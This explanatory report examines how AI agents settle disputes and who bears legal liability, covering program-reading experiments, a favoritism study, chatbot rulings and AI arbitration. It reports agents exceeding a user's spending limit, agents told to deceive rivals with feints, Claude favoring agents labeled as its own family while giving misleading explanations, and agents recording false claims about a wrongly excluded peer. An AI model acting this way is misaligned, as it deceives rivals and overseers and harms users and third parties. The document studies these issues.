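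An agent can benefit from reading a rival's program even if it sometimes misreads it. Suppose heir A's agent spends only $10,000 when it predicts that B's program will do the same, and these predictions are right 88 per cent of the time. A gets $40,000 when the prediction is right and $15,000 when it is wrong, so A averages 0.88 × $40,000 + 0.12 × $15,000 = $37,000 in those cases, much more than the $20,000 from an all-out fight. But a rival who knew which programs the agent misreads could deliberately write one of them.

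Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this danger by having agents write programs for each other to read, and rewrite them after each of ten rounds. Some agents were told to deceive their opponents when doing so would benefit them. They used feints and tried to exploit weaknesses in the other program, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. All the agents ran on one model, Kimi K2, so an agent that was better at deception might have done better against one that was worse at reading programs. The method also works only if the readable program controls what the agent does.

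In the migration conflict, the losing agents conceded without a contract or any threat of punishment. That is encouraging, but they lost nothing by conceding, and nobody had told them that their user would lose a customer or a job if the program ended up in Rust. Their willingness to concede could also be a weakness in a commercial dispute, since a rival could propose a test it expected to win and count on the other agent to accept the result.

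Agents can also stick to a decision for too long. Kozobarich observed the AI Village, a long-running project where 27 agents from several companies work together for eight hours a day. During a game with secret saboteurs, the agents voted out one agent after it had technical problems. The next day, a human administrator told them that the problems had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that the excluded agent had made false claims. A settlement should be hard for the loser to escape, but agents also need a way to correct mistakes.

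### Favoritism between model families

Agents from rival companies will often run on different models, so a fair settlement requires them to treat those models alike. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested something close to this. It defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for its own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm another being whose welfare may matter. Whether AI models have any welfare is disputed, and the study measured only whether models behaved as if other models had welfare.

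The researchers placed five models in seven settings: Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In one, an agent could give up its place in a computer queue so that another could finish its work. In others, it could comfort a struggling agent or protect one that was the subject of an experiment. Claude showed regard for the other agent 38 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 32 per cent for the other models.

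Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than others, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. Averaged across the settings, the difference in treatment was up to 13 percentage points. Claude's bias appeared in five of the seven settings, but one of those five results did not replicate.

The clearest evidence comes from a simulated purchasing task in which Claude could give resources to another agent. Cassel and colleagues sometimes mislabeled the other agent's model, and found that the label had a significant effect on how often Claude shared but the actual model did not. Claude shared resources 51 per cent of the time with a GPT model labeled as Claude, but only 15 per cent of the time with a Claude model labeled as GPT.

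Suppose two haulage companies' agents dispute a loading bay 100 times a year, and one company's agent runs on Claude. If it behaved as in the purchasing task, it would give way 51 times to a rival labeled as Claude and 15 times to one labeled as GPT. The rival labeled as GPT would get 36 fewer turns because of its label, so its company would have an obvious reason to lie about which model it used.

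Asking Claude to explain its decisions might not reveal the bias. It usually said that it shared with an agent labeled as Claude because this was efficient, and that it refused an agent with another label because it had to focus on its own task. It also rated the two models as about equally capable. An auditor would therefore do better to swap the labels and see whether the decisions change.

Hiding the labels might remove most of the bias, since the actual model made no significant difference. An agent could still guess what the other party is from its writing style, or ask. Companies could also use an arbiter that applies a fixed formula without using the label, but many disputes are too complicated for a formula.

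Cassel and colleagues tested how agents help one another, not how they judge disputes. But they cite other research in which models acting as judges favored their own answers, so an AI arbitrator may also favor agents from its own family. Two rivals could choose an arbitrator from a company that neither of them uses. They should still test it with swapped labels, because Grok's harshness towards its own family shows that a model's bias does not always favor its own family.

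### A more demanding test

The migration experiment is the most direct evidence that agents can end a conflict without a mediator, but its conditions were unusual. Every agent in an episode was a copy of the same Claude model, which may have made it easier for them to accept each other's reasoning. The researchers gave the agents conflicting tasks and enough access to lock one another out. No agent had a reputation that would survive the episode, and no customer lost money. All 120 episodes with each model repeated one scenario, so even a precise result may not carry over to a dispute over a contract or a debt.

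A better test would recruit companies that already use agents from different providers and have real but modest disputes, for example over delivery slots or a shared budget. Before each dispute, people on both sides would privately rank the possible outcomes and write down what they would concede. The organizers would then randomly assign the dispute to one of four procedures, in which the agents negotiate freely, write a binding contract, submit the case to a fixed arbiter or ask a person. With about 200 disputes per procedure, the organizers could usually detect a difference between settlement rates of 80 and 90 per cent.

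The agents should keep their names and records for several months, so that those that break promises can lose future business. The organizers could hide or swap the model labels in some disputes to measure favoritism. They should also count a settlement as a success only if it falls within what the people had said they would accept, a standard the Rust agent's victory might not have met.

Finally, the organizers should sometimes give the losing agent a chance to profit by breaking the agreement. If losing agents kept the agreement when breaking it would earn their company $5, but not when it would earn $500, companies would know roughly how large a dispute they could leave to their agents without a deposit or an enforceable contract.

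## Whether a settlement between agents binds people, and who answers for it

If an agent would break a settlement to earn its company $500, somebody has to be able to enforce it. Courts enforce agreements against people and companies, but PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that nobody can hold an AI agent itself legally responsible under existing American law. So when agents make a bad deal, a person or company has to bear the loss, and the law does not always make clear which.

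Suppose Nora, who owns a flat in Boston, tells her agent to hire a builder to put in a new kitchen for no more than $20,000. The agent negotiates with the agent of Tom, a builder, accepts a price of $26,000 that includes custom oak cabinets, and pays a $2,600 deposit. Tom spends $7,000 on wood cut to fit Nora's kitchen. Three days later Nora reads the contract and refuses to go ahead. Tom can resell the wood for only $1,000, so he loses $6,000 on it, plus the $4,000 profit he expected from the job.

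| What a court decides | What Tom can claim | What happens after counting the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| The contract binds Nora | $10,000 for the wood and the lost profit | Nora pays another $7,400 |
| There is no contract, but Nora must make up for Tom's reliance on the offer | $6,000 for the wood | Nora pays another $3,400 |
| Nora owes nothing | Nothing | Tom returns $2,600 |

### Whether the acceptance binds Nora

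If Nora had sent a human representative, a court would ask what authority that person had. Actual authority is what the principal allowed, and Nora set that limit at $20,000. Apparent authority is the authority the principal led the other side to believe the representative had. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this distinction to customer-service chatbots, where a business may have to honor a discount it never approved.

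Tom would rely on apparent authority, because the offer came through Nora's own account and $26,000 is an ordinary price for a kitchen. His case would be weaker if Nora's agent had mentioned the limit or accepted $260,000. Nora would weaken her own case by letting Tom install the cabinets before she objected, because a court could treat her silence as approval.

However, an AI agent is not a legal agent, which is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, owes them duties and can be sued for breaching them. If a human representative had ignored the limit, whoever lost money could have sued that representative. Courts may apply the rules on apparent authority to AI agents, but *Delegating to Machines*, a set of slides, notes that courts have yet to work out how far such authority extends.

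Nora can't escape the contract just because no person read it. Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* provides that two parties' electronic agents may form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed the terms. It is part of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which 49 states and the District of Columbia have adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. New York has its own statute.

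These laws make such a contract possible but do not settle whether this one is valid. According to Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent*, the open question is when a principal's earlier delegation and the agent's later actions together amount to consent. People disagreed about the answer before UETA existed. TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word* describes a 1999 memorandum to UETA's drafters that would have treated an electronic agent's operations as its user's acts, but kept defenses for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and unpredictable operation. The legal scholars Ayres and Balkin take a stricter view, arguing that contract law depends on what people outwardly do, so someone who uses an AI agent to make contracts cannot escape a contract by saying they did not know what the agent was doing.

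UETA lets individuals cancel some contracts made in error if they had no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. Its wording best fits a shopper who mistypes an order on a seller's automated website. It is less clear whether the rule also covers a mistake by the shopper's own agent. To reduce the risk of cancelled contracts, the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* recommends that companies build in ways to catch errors before a purchase.

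### The United Nations' answer

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) published a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can use as a template for their own laws. It treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action. Under this rule, Nora would be the one who accepted Tom's offer, even though the result surprised her.

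Attribution identifies the person behind an action but does not determine what that person owes. UNCITRAL leaves that to other law, such as the rules on mistake, and does not deal with any claim Nora may have against the company that provided her agent.

An optional article would let Nora disown the acceptance if she could not reasonably have expected it and Tom knew, or was in a position to know, that she did not expect it. Nora could probably meet the first condition if the provider had promised that its agent would respect her limit. She would probably fail the second, because Tom would have had no reason to question $26,000. At $260,000 she would have a good chance of meeting both.

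This article protects people from absurd deals but not from moderately bad ones, which are probably more common and harder to notice. It does give Tom some security, because without it he would have to worry about secret limits whenever he bought materials.

### Early rulings on chatbots

No published decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to deal with a buyer's agent that overspent. Courts have mostly considered what companies' chatbots told the public.

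The best-known early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares. It replied that passengers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused a refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

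The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between the fares Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares. Moffatt would have received the same amount if the tribunal had enforced the chatbot's promise, but the tribunal based the award on negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on them.

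The ruling helps Tom less than it might seem to, because he would have to show that Nora owed him a duty of care and was careless. A homeowner who gave her agent a clear limit can argue that she was careful. The ruling would be more useful to Nora if Tom's agent had promised her a kitchen for $18,000 and Tom had refused to build it at that price.

German courts have also held companies responsible for what their chatbots say. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's misstatements to consumers, rejecting the defense that the chatbot was a third party. A Hamburg court held Grok's operator liable for the chatbot's false public claim that an association received government funding, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).

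A Chinese court reached the opposite conclusion. Sixth Tone reports that a chatbot invented a university campus and told a user it would pay him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. He sued its developer for nearly 10,000 yuan, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the court held that an AI system cannot act as anyone's agent or representative, and that the chatbot's promise did not express the developer's intent.

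The results can be reconciled, because Air Canada used its chatbot to tell customers about fares, whereas the Chinese developer had not offered its chatbot as a way to obtain compensation. Nora is closer to Air Canada, because she set up her agent to hire a builder. But she also gave it a private limit, and none of these courts had to decide how much such a limit should count against someone who did not know about it.

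In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for AI agents, in a passage quoted by the digital rights group EFF. The judges called Perplexity's assistant a tool, but only in interpreting the word "whoever" in an anti-hacking law, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains.

### Getting the deposit back

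Nora might first ask her bank to return the $2,600, but she would probably fail if her agent paid from her bank account. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that American consumer rules presume a transfer is authorized if the customer gave the agent the means to make it, even if the agent went further than the customer intended.

With a credit card, the bank would again ask about actual or apparent authority. But cardholders can also dispute goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the loss. So whether Nora or Tom has to go to court to get the money could depend on how Nora's agent paid.

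Nora could also claim against her agent's provider. Mondaq regards the provider's liability as the unresolved part of the law. Visa now requires such providers to verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records. Compliance protects a provider from Visa's penalties, but not from claims by a customer who says the agent exceeded its authority.

Nora would need evidence of what she approved and what the agent decided alone. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* describes a system that records the terms a merchant offered and those an agent accepted, and holds expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. The retailer Target instead treats an agent's choices as the customer's own.

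It would be better if Tom learned about the limit before he bought the wood. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests protocols that tell other parties the limits of an agent's authority. But if Nora's agent announced that it could spend $20,000, Tom would have little reason to offer a lower price. Instead, a neutral program could store the limit and report only whether an agreed price is within it. The program could check just once, after both agents had committed to a price, so that Tom's agent couldn't find the limit by trial and error.

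### An AI arbitrator for the kitchen

Suppose Tom's standard terms send disputes to arbitration, a private process where a neutral person makes a decision that courts will enforce. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Both parties must agree to use it, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

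The kitchen quarrel resembles the disputes the tool was built for, because the contract, the agents' messages and Tom's invoices contain most of the evidence. The AI would sort the claims, analyse the evidence, apply the law and draft an award. A human arbitrator trained by the association would then review the draft, revise it if necessary and issue the award, according to the association's one-page description (AAA-ICDR (2025)).

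Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* reports that the association, which runs the tool, expects it to save at least 20 to 25 per cent of the time and 35 per cent of the cost. No independent results seem to have appeared since the launch. In February 2026 the association was still using the tool only for construction disputes based on documents, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026).

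The most useful figure would be how often the human arbitrator changes the draft, but it would be hard to interpret. An arbitrator who changes nothing may have received an excellent draft or may have stopped reading carefully. The association could find out which by having other arbitrators decide some of the same cases without seeing the draft.

Some companies want to remove the human arbitrator. Forbes Hrvatska's *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud* describes the Internet Court, a service on the GenLayer blockchain in which an AI jury weighs the evidence and decides within minutes. One of GenLayer's founders says that hiring a lawyer over a $10,000 dispute makes no sense, and that his system might resolve it for a few cents. So far, it has been used for more modest tasks, such as judging disputed images for a social platform.

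In the European Union, both services could face stricter rules. The AI Act classes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. The same applies to AI used similarly in alternative dispute resolution if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The Act exempts some tools that do only narrow or preparatory work, but a system that drafts a whole award would have difficulty qualifying. Companies that sell high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

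A court would give Nora only limited protection against a bad award. American judges can set an award aside for reasons such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but generally not because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong. An award made without a human arbitrator may also be hard to enforce. French law, for example, allows only natural persons to arbitrate domestic cases. If courts would not enforce its awards, a service like the Internet Court would depend on money that the parties had deposited in advance.

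### Whether consent in advance is enough

Some supporters of automated settlement think a person's agreement to the procedure should be enough. People already give up most of their right to appeal when they choose ordinary arbitration, and requiring human review of every award would take away much of the saving. Tom can claim at most another $7,400, and a lawyer's fees could take most of that, so he may get no decision at all unless he can get a cheap one.

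Critics reply that people rarely read standard terms, let alone negotiate them. Nora's position is worse, because her agent accepted the arbitration clause as part of the contract she disputes. If the agent had no authority to make that contract, it may have had no authority to accept the clause either. American courts generally decide for themselves whether someone agreed to arbitrate at all, so a slow lawsuit over that question could delay Tom's otherwise quick award.

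Nora could consent more clearly by accepting a dispute procedure herself when she sets up the agent, separately from any particular deal. The provider could tell her who would decide disputes, up to what amount, and how to reach a person. This would meet most of the objection about authority, but it would give her less freedom of choice if every provider offered the same terms. She could have a real choice if the provider asked her after a dispute started, but whichever side expected to lose would then have a reason to refuse.

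Consent cannot justify harm to someone who never gave it. Suppose Nora's and Tom's agents settle the dispute themselves. Tom will build the kitchen for $22,000, and Nora's agent lets him work five nights so he can finish sooner and save $2,000. Both are better off than if they had kept fighting, but the nurse who lives upstairs loses a week's sleep.

The settlement does not bind the nurse, so she can still complain to the city or sue, but a lawsuit would cost far more than the sleep is worth to her. A human reviewer might not help either, because one who saw only Nora's and Tom's documents would not know that the nurse exists. A rule that agents may not agree to night work without the neighbors' consent would protect her better, along with a cheap way to complain if agents break it. Customers who pay more after sellers' agents settle on a price need similar protection, which competition law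 is meant to provide.

For Nora and Tom, an optional appeal may work better than automatic review. Suppose the loser can appeal to a human arbitrator for a $300 fee, refunded if the appeal succeeds. If Nora has lost $7,400, the appeal is worth making when her chance of success is above about 4 per cent. If she has lost $200, her chance must be above 60 per cent. A flat fee protects people with large losses but leaves most small mistakes uncorrected. Agents might also appeal nearly every large award automatically. To address the small cases, the operator could have people review a random sample and compensate the losers when a review reveals a repeated error.

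### Who should pay for the agent's mistake

Even a perfect procedure needs a rule about who bears the loss. The choice affects how careful each party will be the next time.

| Who bears the loss | What the rule encourages | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The other side (Tom) | Checking an agent's authority before relying on it | Sellers delay work or refuse to deal with agents |
| The user (Nora) | Clear instructions and a careful choice of agent | Users can't see or repair most faults |
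| The agent's provider | Hard limits, good records and testing | Higher prices, and agents that ask about everything |
| The model's developer | Models that follow instructions more reliably | The developer sees neither the mandate nor the deal |
| The marketplace | Checks on every agent that trades there | Large marketplaces may exclude small providers |
| An insurer | Lower premiums for safer agents | Fully insured parties have less reason to be careful |

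Suppose one deal in 1,000 goes wrong as Nora's did and wastes $6,000, an average of $6 per deal. If Nora spent twenty minutes checking each contract and valued that time at $10, each check would cost more than it saved. Her agent's provider could prevent the mistake with a simple program outside the AI model that rejects any price above the user's limit. Once written, the program would cost almost nothing to run.

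But if users bear the $6, the provider has little reason to write it. Participants in Project Deal often did not notice when a weaker agent cost them money, so a safer agent may not win many customers. This is a good argument for making providers pay whenever an agent breaks an exact limit, even when the user can't prove carelessness.

The argument is weaker when the user's instructions are vague. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) warns that an agent can overstep its authority by filling gaps in its user's instructions. If Nora had asked for "a nice kitchen at a sensible price", she would have been in the best position to prevent the misunderstanding. A provider that had to pay for every disappointment would make its agent ask her about every small detail, or stop offering to hire builders.

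The Hangzhou court worried about such effects and warned that strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was not at fault, could hold back AI innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. The court's approach requires users to prove that the developer was at fault and that they suffered harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that answers millions of questions for free, but it would be much harder on Nora, because the provider holds most of the evidence about why its agent ignored her limit.

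Businesses can agree beforehand on who bears which risk. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted. Consumers have less bargaining power, and a provider could use its own standard terms to shift the whole loss back to them. A law that made providers answer for agents that exceed their limits would therefore have to stop providers from contracting out of it.

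With such a law, Tom could recover his $10,000 from Nora, because he had no way of knowing about her limit, and Nora could recover it from her agent's provider. The provider could then claim against the model's developer if their contract allowed it. To spare Tom and Nora two cases, the marketplace could pay Tom at once from a fund that providers finance, then collect the money from the provider whose agent broke its limit.
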